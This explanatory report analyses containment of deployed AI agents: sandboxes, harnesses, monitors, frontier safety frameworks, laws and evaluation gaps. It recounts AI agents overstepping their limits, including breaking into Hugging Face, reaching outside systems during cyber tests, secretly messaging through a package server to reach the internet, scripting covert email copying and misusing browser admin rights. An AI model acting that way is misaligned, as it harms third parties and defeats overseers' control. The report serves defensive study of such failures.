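# Analysing containment failures in deployed AI systems

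## What containment of an AI system means

Containment of an AI system is the set of technical and organisational limits that keep its actions within what its operator has authorised. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for it. Containment includes barriers, such as a network rule that blocks a connection, and the means to detect when a barrier has failed and stop what follows. The subject draws on computer security, where engineers learned to isolate untrusted programs, and on safety engineering, which supplied much of its vocabulary.

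The subject became more urgent when developers connected language models to tools, because a model that can run commands can delete a database as well as give bad advice. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached the systems of real organisations that had no part in the tests. Raftari (2026) compared these cases in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* and concluded that security must cover the whole execution system, meaning the model, its tools, identities, networks and monitors, and the people with authority over it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, likewise distinguish a model, which is a program that processes inputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components for practical use.

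### A coding agent and its surroundings

Suppose a company uses AI to maintain its billing software. A developer files a ticket reporting that invoices dated 29 February are wrong. A language model receives the ticket and a copy of the code, proposes an edit, runs the tests, reads the results and tries again until the tests pass. An agent is a model that runs in a loop like this, planning, using tools and reacting to the results.

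The model produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. It also turns output such as "run the tests" into commands that a computer carries out. Those commands run in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. Here the sandbox is a virtual computer in the cloud that holds a copy of the company's billing code and nothing else from the company.

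Engineers differ on whether to put the harness inside or outside the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, keeps it outside. Its test software sends commands into the sandbox, so nothing happens there that the software did not initiate, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. NemoClaw, an agent platform discussed in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), runs the whole agent inside the sandbox.

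The agent needs a library for handling dates to repair the invoices. Programmers usually download such libraries from public servers, but the company has blocked outbound network access (connections from the sandbox to anything outside it), except to an internal server that supplies software packages. The agent accesses that server with credentials, such as a password or access token, which identify the agent and determine what it is allowed to do. OpenAI ran many of its training and test jobs this way before July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked on an isolated cloud computer, some tasks had no internet access, and the models could install software through an internally hosted package service. Other designs let the agent connect to a short list of approved internet domains. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a proposal for running agents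 in very small virtual machines, describes this as the common way to limit connections.

The remaining two parts are a monitor and a human responder. The monitor is software, sometimes a second model, that examines the agent's commands or network traffic and raises an alarm or blocks a step. The responder receives the alarm and can end the run. Some harnesses involve a person earlier. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) sorts a coding agent's actions into three tiers (reading, editing inside the sandbox, and full access) and requires human approval for the full-access tier, which covers network connections, credentials and publishing packages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets its user choose the level of approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes its modes, which range from full autonomy to approval of every tool call.

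### Authorised, reachable and taken actions

Three sets of actions are enough to define containment precisely.

- **Authorised actions (A)** are those the operator allows. The coding agent may read and edit the billing code, run its tests and download libraries from the package server.
- **Reachable actions (R)** are those the system is technically able to perform, whether or not anyone wants it to.
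- **Taken actions (T)** are those it performs.

The actions a system takes (T) are always among those it can reach (R), but some reachable actions may fall outside the set it is authorised to take (A). If any do (R ∖ A is not empty), the system has a latent weakness. A containment failure occurs when the system takes an unauthorised action and nothing prevents or stops it in time, whether or not any component broke.

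The package server needs its own internet connection to download new libraries. If it also fetches other web pages on request, the agent can reach the public internet through it, even though the sandbox has no connection and nobody authorised one. This weakness has no effect as long as the agent requests only libraries. GitLab, which sells its own coding agent, states the general rule that each approved service extends what the agent can reach, because anyone who gains control of the service can also use its connections. A sandbox therefore protects only where every relevant effect has to pass through it, a condition that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* states explicitly.

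Instructing the agent to use the package server only for packages does not change R. The instruction may change what the model tries, but as Raftari points out, a written statement of scope does not constrain a process until someone translates it into identities, routes and permissions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) ranks prompt instructions as the weakest control and enforced containment as the strongest, because enforced containment does not depend on the model's cooperation.

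Operators have no complete list of either A or R. The reachable set, R, includes actions that depend on undiscovered software flaws. A more skilled model can find more of these flaws, so R grows even when the sandbox and its settings stay the same. An estimate of R made for last year's model may therefore be wrong for this year's. R also depends on how components combine. Shell access, a shared credential and a package server may each look acceptable in a review but together provide a way out, so Raftari recommends that reviewers test what the components can do in combination.

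The authorised set is hard to pin down for a different reason: operators keep much of it in their heads, and the permissions that software checks only roughly match it. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper on company security, describes a hypothetical agent that is authorised to read sales reports but requests a sensitive strategy document. An older kind of access check allows the request because it comes from a valid identity on a valid machine, even though the document has nothing to do with the work of the person who prompted the agent. Similarly, a password that an agent finds on the open internet makes an action reachable without authorising it.

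Containment can also block actions that an agent is authorised to take. A sandbox that blocks a library the agent needs can make it useless for the task, even though the agent is well contained. The harm can go beyond lost work, because OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some turned to riskier, out-of-bounds methods as they spent more effort.

The operator also needs to decide what "in time" means, preferably in advance. Disclosing a secret to an outsider cannot be undone, so a safeguard must act before the disclosure is complete. If the agent starts deleting old files that have a backup, a responder may have an hour to act. Whether an alarm that somebody reads the next morning is in time therefore depends on the action.

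Security teams also use "containment" to mean withdrawing an account's access after a warning sign, as *Beyond Zero* does. "Loss of control" refers to a much more serious failure. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel applies the term where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. One forbidden download that nobody catches in time is a containment failure even if the responder could have ended the run with a click.

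### Misbehaviour, containment failure and harm

Model misbehaviour concerns how the model's actions compare with what its developer and operator intended, while containment failure concerns what the whole system allows to happen. People often confuse the two, but either can occur without the other, as four invented episodes from the billing company illustrate.

| | Containment holds | Containment fails |
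|---|---|---|
| **The model acts as intended** | The agent corrects the date error, downloads one library from the package server and submits the change for review. | The agent runs the company's test script, as the ticket asks. The script contains the address of the live billing database, the connection succeeds, and the test deletes last month's invoices. |
| **The model does not act as intended** | The agent cannot get the tests to pass and tries to copy a solution from a public website. The network rule blocks the connection, the monitor raises an alarm and a responder ends the run. | The agent makes the same attempt through the package server, which fetches the page. Nobody notices until the following week. |

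The deleted invoices are the easiest case to overlook. The model did what the ticket asked, and more training in good behaviour might not have prevented the deletion. The failure was that a test sandbox could write to a live database. Google's account of its 2026 test is similar. According to a company official whom Raftari cites, the model believed that the real websites it entered were within the scope of the exercise.

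Containment failure is also distinct from harm. In safety engineering, harm covers injury, damage to property or the environment and, in the wording of *Definitions*, any other loss "considered by regulation or stakeholders to be deleterious". A containment failure need not cause harm. The web page that the agent fetched through the package server may have been harmless, but the company's limits still failed to prevent the agent from fetching it. An organisation that looks for containment failures only where harm occurred will miss most of the failures that cause none. Harm can also occur while containment holds, for instance if the agent's authorised and reviewed correction contains an arithmetic error that bills ten thousand customers twice.

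### Hazards, safeguards, failure modes and near misses

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangers in complex systems, a hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment (Thomas, 2013, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses nearly the same words. At the billing company, the hazard is that the sandbox can open the live database and holds credentials that work there. The worst-case condition is the wrong address in the test script. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard more loosely, as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. The STPA definition is more useful for containment because an engineer can find a state and remove it before any event takes place.

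A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits an unauthorised action. The network rule and the monitor are safeguards, and so is the responder if they are awake and have the authority to end the run.

A failure mode is a specific way in which a safeguard, or an arrangement of safeguards, can fail. Ladkin quotes Nancy Leveson's 1995 definition of failure as the inability of a system or component to perform its intended function for a specified time under specified conditions. GitLab documents an example in its own product. Its sandbox starts only under certain conditions, one of which is that the job has enough privileges to create it. If a condition is missing, the agent's job runs without the sandbox and the log shows a warning. The job can finish normally, so someone who looks only at the result sees nothing wrong. GitLab has since added a setting that makes such jobs fail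 instead, but warns that it cannot guarantee isolation where a project supplies its own software image.

RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* lists many more failure modes, grouped by part of the system, from shared credentials to misconfigured containers. It also claims, without providing data, that most real-world failures start in the code that connects the parts rather than in the model. The definition should include failures caused by how components are combined, because a system can allow an unauthorised action even when every component works as intended.

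A near miss is an event that would have become a containment failure had one more thing gone differently. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI disclosed one in November 2026, in which an agent whose context had been reset wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. A routine block by the first safeguard hardly counts as a near miss. When a monitor catches something that the network rule should have stopped, the event does count, and the company learns that the rule does not work before a containment failure occurs.

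### Which systems count as deployed

For containment, a system counts as deployed once its actions can affect real infrastructure, whether it serves customers, works inside a company or runs in a training or test job. Bengio and colleagues define deployment as putting a system into operational use and making it available to users in real-world settings, which excludes laboratory tests. An analysis of containment has to include such tests because a command from a test job can reach a third party's server just as a command from a commercial product can.

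The operator's beliefs about the internet connection do not matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. It also describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. In each case the model took unauthorised actions on real systems. A definition that left out test runs would exclude much of the best-documented evidence on containment.

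That evidence is limited because laboratories often switch off safeguards during tests to measure a model's full capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had none of the cyber safeguards, system prompts (standing instructions) or automatic reviews that accompany the company's products. The model behind most of the activity was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than any customer can buy.

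OpenAI tried afterwards to measure the difference. The model's tendency to compromise systems outside its task could fall to less than one per cent of the original level when it ran with the harness and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. A reviewing model available in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. Both results are preliminary and come from the developer itself. The first measures how often the model tries to compromise such systems, which is a fact about T, and does not show how far it could get if it tried.

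Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose in *AI Sandboxes* that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. The claim that customers' agents would behave as the July agents did still needs a test with the product's safeguards switched on. A claim about the package server needs less evidence, because a flaw in that software is present wherever a company installs the same version. However, the July runs cannot establish how often an agent inside a customer product would find and use the flaw.

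## How organisations assess AI risk

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ask whether a new model could help to cause a catastrophe. A billing company that deploys the model as a coding agent asks whether the agent will lose data, break a law or drive away customers. Neither can assess containment alone, because the developer knows more about what the model can do and the billing company knows more about which systems and data the agent can access.

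Developers publish their methods in frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" models are the most capable of their time). METR, an organisation that tests such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The best known are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026).

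### From a severe harm to a release decision

All three companies follow roughly the same procedure under different names. Each names a severe harm, sets a threshold for the capabilities that could cause it, tests the model against that threshold, chooses safeguards, judges the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model.

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three possible sources of such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and the risks of automated AI research and misaligned models (models that behave in ways their developers did not intend). Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons,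 and one each for sabotage by misaligned AI and automated research. None of these lists includes an agent deleting a customer's invoices or reading a stranger's files, because the organisations consider containment failures only as possible steps towards far greater harm.

To set a threshold, Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable routes from a model to a severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with tools but without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or can plan and carry out new attacks on such systems when given a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model it had not yet released. In September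 it classified Astra as Critical. This threshold bears directly on containment because such skill widens the range of actions a model can reach.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends on the setting as well as the model. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act autonomously and covertly. The same model could therefore meet the threshold inside Anthropic but not at the billing company.

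Some thresholds are hard to apply. Anthropic considers AI research automated if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and doubled progress would make it about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

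Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first external release. It sets an alert level below the real threshold so that a model does not cross the threshold unnoticed between tests. Testers also give the model suitable software and a realistic computing budget, because the model alone would appear weaker than the systems people will build with it. If the model stays below every threshold, Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable for further development and release. The framework's assessment ends there, without considering what customers will connect the model to.

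Google DeepMind uses two kinds of safeguard for models that cross a threshold. Security mitigations prevent theft or alteration of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Deployment mitigations include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and verifying its users. Anthropic's current protections likewise combine security controls with classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Most of these measures protect against people who would steal or misuse the model, whereas containment limits which systems the model can reach. Some security measures also help with containment. Google DeepMind notes that protecting the weights also guards against a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere, and the security level it recommends may include a rule that untrusted inputs be processed only in sandboxes.

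Assessing the risk that remains after safeguards are applied relies heavily on judgement. Google DeepMind's assessors consider how the safeguards performed in tests, how widely the company will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse and what competing models already offer. For the most serious thresholds, they add a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The company acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

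The companies differ in how much they disclose about who decides. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leadership, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects part of the board. If the case for going ahead depends largely on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

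Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the governance section as thin and the company for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The criticism seems fair, since outsiders can't tell from the framework who can refuse a release.

A failed assessment no longer stops work automatically at Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, for instance when it has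 a clear lead or when every close competitor has strong safety measures. Anthropic's argument has some force for catastrophes that any of several developers could cause, but it is weaker for containment, because a developer whose agent enters a stranger's network has caused that harm itself, whatever its competitors are doing.

The policy still allows Anthropic to stop voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

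### Internal use and test runs

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, so a risk assessment done at release would have come too late. Whether a framework covers a test run depends on how its developer defines deployment.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, once a model reaches a threshold for misuse, the company must judge its deployment mitigations adequate before external release, but not before internal use or further development. For automated research and misalignment, the requirement also covers "high-risk internal deployment", but still not further development. Google DeepMind does not define "high-risk" where it sets this rule. A capability test in a sandbox most naturally counts as further development, so the framework would not require a review of deployment mitigations before the test, even if the sandbox had an open route to the internet. The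 company's ordinary security rules would still apply.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers every publicly deployed model, plus internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It also covers every internal model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may already be in use during that time. In its November announcement, Anthropic added a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones.

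Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on review before internal deployment and on sandboxing and monitoring during training and evaluations. Its argument about misalignment has eight claims. The first four concern what the models can do covertly and how likely they are to be misaligned, and only the fifth and sixth concern whether safeguards would limit the harm.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for models rated Critical. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when the July tests ran, so the framework did not yet require safeguards during development for the models that escaped.

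OpenAI has since added rules for its research environments. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it acknowledges that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had missed some runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI has also begun to require network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. It says it will extend its Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together across training and deployment.

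Outside evaluators could check such rules, but most have only tested models through an external interface. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators need access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This suggests that outsiders can find weaknesses a developer has missed, although the trial was small. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July incident, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments that include the security controls and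 permissions of internal agents.

### Companies that deploy another company's model

The billing company cannot run tests like these on the model it rents and has little need to. Its main concern is the installation. Companies commonly use two general guides for this.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions. Under Govern, the billing company decides who is accountable for the agent and writes down its rules. Under Map, it describes what the agent is for, whom it affects and which parts it depends on, including software and data from other companies. Under Measure, it tests the agent's reliability and security. Under Manage, it decides which risks to reduce or accept, and makes sure somebody can switch the agent off.

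NIST's Map function fits containment particularly well because it directs attention to components that the company did not build. However, NIST leaves the level of detail to the user, so a team can record "internal package server" as a component without finding out what the server can connect to.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires the organisation to assess and treat AI risks, consider the effects on individuals and society, carry out internal audits and have top management review the results. An independent body can certify compliance. Certification shows that the organisation has a working process for managing risk, but not that a particular sandbox is secure. The organisation also defines the scope of its management system, so it can include a coding agent but leave out the server that supplies the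 agent's software.

Many larger companies divide this work roughly according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. The teams that build and run a product are responsible for managing its risks. Risk and compliance specialists set rules, advise the product teams and challenge their judgements. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board. Security teams do not fit neatly into this model because they often run controls, such as network rules, and also set standards for the controls other teams run.

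At the billing company, the product team would own the agent and decide which actions it needs. The security team would approve the sandbox and its network connections. The risk team would enter the agent in a register of AI systems and record the main risks, probably using the model developer's published test results. The audit team would later check that the entry exists and that somebody signed the approvals.

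### What the law requires assessors to examine

The main laws on frontier AI apply to the companies that develop the models. The billing company is only a customer, so it has no duties under these laws, although it may benefit from the information developers must publish.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to examine four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must consider a model's capabilities and tendencies, and circumstances such as its access to tools and the degree of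 human oversight. They must also assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking these risks.

Charnock and colleagues note that the Code also calls for independent external evaluators. Under that provision, the evaluators assess models, which does not necessarily involve access to the developer's networks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further on internal use. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, by default every three months. However, the law counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more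 than a billion dollars in damage.

OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in response to California's law and the EU Code. It defines loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", including cases in which the model evades its developer's or user's controls. This definition is broader than the harms in the Preparedness Framework because it could cover an agent that escapes a sandbox unnoticed, even if the agent does no damage.

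Illinois' SB 315 (2026) requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. They must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the relevant section of the law. The audit can establish that a developer has met its obligations. Whether it would uncover a weak sandbox depends on how precisely the developer has described its safeguards, because an auditor can hardly test compliance with a commitment the developer never made. The annual outside review that Anthropic commissions under its own policy has the same limit by design, since it focuses on whether the company followed its procedures rather than on outcomes.

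In his November essay, Amodei called for required risk assessments to cover models that AI companies use internally, and for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties.

### One weakness in the package server

A weakness like the unintended route to the internet through the billing company's package server can go undetected under all of these schemes. Only NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are meant for such a company. The others would be relevant if a model developer used the same setup in its own research environment, as OpenAI did.

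| Scheme | Question that could expose the weakness | How the weakness could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework | Are the safeguards for a high-risk internal deployment adequate? | The server supports a test or training run, for which the framework does not require this review. |
| Anthropic's policy | Would sandboxing and monitoring limit sabotage by an internal model? | Assessors find a catastrophe unlikely without tracing every network route. |
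| OpenAI's rules since August 2026 | Could one compromised service open a way to the internet? | Engineers have not yet moved this server to the new controls. |
| NIST's framework | Which outside components does the agent depend on? | The product team lists the server but does not check where it can connect. |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Who is responsible for treating this risk? | The company has left the server outside the scope of its AI management system. |
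| EU Code of Practice | Could the model's access to tools contribute to a loss of control? | Evaluators test the model in a different environment, with no such server. |
| SB 53 | Could a model circumvent oversight during internal use? | The developer sees no link between the server and a catastrophe. |
| SB 315 | Has the developer complied with its duties? | The developer's published framework does not mention supporting services. |

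Ownership of the server is just as uncertain. Suppose the billing company's infrastructure engineers installed it to make downloads faster and more reliable, years before anyone considered using a coding agent. They regard it as ordinary office software, while the product team regards it as a utility, like electricity. The security team approves the sandbox because its only permitted connection is to an internal address. The risk team leaves the server off its register because the register covers AI systems. The auditors find that all the required approvals were signed.

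Each team has done its job as the company defined it. The product team knows what the agent is authorised to do, and the infrastructure engineers know part of what it can reach, but nobody is responsible for comparing the two. The product team is the obvious choice, since it introduced the agent and so turned a harmless feature of the server into a way out. This only works if the infrastructure engineers have to tell the product team what the server can do, and somebody has the authority to disconnect the agent while the teams work that out.

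Organisations can miss even a clear warning, as OpenAI's experience shows. According to OpenAI, its package server was meant to reduce direct contact with outside servers and improve reliability, and many research jobs accessed it with the same credential. Around 26 May 2026, an internal team observed agents exchanging messages through the server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

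The server then failed under heavy use on 4 July. The next day responders discovered that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline. They removed the shared credential from new jobs and restricted the requests that agents could make. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way to exchange messages through an internal package server and had reached the public internet.

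A single problem had appeared to OpenAI's staff as strange behaviour by agents, a security alert and a server outage. A shared record of risks might have helped them connect these events, but only if one person had been responsible for the server's role as a boundary as well as for keeping it running. OpenAI now sends the most serious alerts to its safety, security and research teams together, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

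## Why assessments centre on the model's intended behaviour

OpenAI's package server became a way out of the sandbox during tests meant to measure the models. Many researchers think AI assessors in general study the model closely but hardly examine its surroundings.

The claim has two parts: assessors examine the model more than the whole deployed system, and they mainly ask whether the model behaves as its developer intended. Researchers often assert the first part without giving numbers. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), current evaluations operate "largely at the model level". Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, wrote that most assessments of algorithms ignore the conditions in which a system will operate. A few reviews provide numbers.

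### What the counts cover

The oldest figures date from 2023, when Weidinger and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, gathered every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October. They sorted the evaluations into three layers: what a system can do or produce, how people interact with it, and how it affects society. Google DeepMind (2023) put 85.6 per cent of them in the first layer, 9.1 per cent in the second and 5.3 per cent in the third. The review shows that evaluators rarely looked beyond the model, but not how often they looked at containment, because a test of whether a sandbox blocks a connection would not fit well into any of the three layers.

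Weidinger also contributed to a fuller review, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). Their systematic search found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. It included system cards, in which developers describe a system and the tests they ran on it. Most of the evaluations again dealt with a model's outputs in isolation. Evaluators had examined classifiers and filters less than outputs. This finding is the most relevant to containment, because a filter is a safeguard outside the model.

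Agents were uncommon in 2023. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents publicly available at the end of 2025. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper gives the number as two.) The documentation for nine agents described a sandbox or virtual machine. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents.

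These numbers measure what companies publish, and a company may test its sandbox every week without publishing anything. Staufer and colleagues read public documents and wrote to the companies, but received substantive comments on only four of the agents. Companies in the index that sell agents for business workflows are an exception to the general claim. They mostly define safety as compliance and data security, so the model's behaviour is not their main concern.

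*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve safety frameworks from large developers against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 per cent. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already named. The paper's "containment measures" category covers only security controls that stop someone from stealing a model or stop the model from copying itself out. Stelling and colleagues caution that a framework may not reflect what a company does in practice.

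The counts therefore support the first part of the claim for evaluations published up to 2023 and for agents on the market at the end of 2025. None of the counts is specifically of containment tests, and nobody outside the companies knows how many tests they keep private.

Support for the claim that assessments centre on intended behaviour is weaker. Many evaluations measure capability, which is what a model can do regardless of its developer's intentions. *Safe for Whom?* separates these from propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users. Only propensity tests are about intended behaviour. Neither kind examines the model's surroundings, so neither would reveal that the billing company's test script can open the live database.

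### The case for testing the model first

Assessors who concentrate on the model have a reasonable case. In its best form it has four premises:

1. The model is the least predictable part of the system.
2. A test result travels with the model, while surroundings differ from site to site.
3. The surroundings are ordinary software, which security teams already cover.
4. A model that keeps to its instructions never tests its boundary.

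### Unpredictable models and unpredictable software

It seems sensible to spend most of the testing budget on the model because nobody can tell from its weights what it will do with an unfamiliar task, whereas an engineer can read a network rule and work out what it blocks. OpenAI found an example when it reviewed the training behind the July 2026 incident. A task required an agent to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no control for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, discovered that its browser had full administrative rights, and used them to change the timestamp. Training rewarded the result, and this kind of probing became more common over part of the training run, although nobody had asked for it.

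However, the browser's excessive rights were a fault in the agent's environment, and the agent could not have done this without them. Khlaaf notes that large software systems are now so complex that they, too, can seem unpredictable. Software fails because of design faults, which remain until somebody changes the design, and not because it wears out at a measurable rate as a mechanical part does. OpenAI adds that security gaps often arise from a combination of seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. An installation that passed a review may therefore be insecure a month later.

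As a defender of model testing could point out, such gaps often do little harm until a capable model searches for them. But to rely on this, assessors need to predict what a particular model will do in a particular installation, and they cannot do that by testing the model alone. Unpredictability is also an odd reason to neglect the boundary, because a company depends more on whatever surrounds its agent when it is less able to predict what the agent will do.

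### How far a test result travels

Testing a model once and using the result everywhere saves a lot of work. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so evaluators can learn something about most of these products by studying a handful of models.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that such results show much less than people assume. One of their examples is a phishing email that asks somebody to click on a link before a deadline. Its text may be identical to that of an ordinary business email. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Whether the request is safe depends on facts outside the model, so no test of the model can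 determine it.

They were writing mainly about misuse and thought the argument applied "less strongly" to other failures, such as accidents. They also allowed exceptions, including child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures do belong in the model and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. That seems right as advice on where to put safeguards, but missing context is as serious a problem for containment as it is for phishing. The billing company's agent may have no way of knowing that the address in the test script belongs to a live database, and the developer never tested the model on that script.

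Even if a model makes the same mistake equally often at every site, it will do more damage at some sites than at others. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed on this, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance.

The software around a model can also change how often it misbehaves. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds, which are much like harnesses. The 60,112 scored evaluations covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points, which supports the view that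 results from direct testing still hold when a model runs inside other software.

The third scaffold, which splits a task among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered the average score by 7.3 points. Gringras links the drop to the scaffold usually leaving out the multiple-choice options when it passed questions on, so the copies answered open questions instead. The effect also varied widely between models. On the sycophancy benchmark, this scaffold lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. A buyer could not have predicted the direction of either change from the direct scores alone.

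None of these benchmarks measures containment. Opus 4.6 was also both a test subject and the main tool for building the test software, so Gringras calls for an independent replication. Other researchers have found even larger shifts in systems where several agents act in turn. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), changing only the order of the agents shifted a small Llama model's approval rates by up to 59 percentage points.

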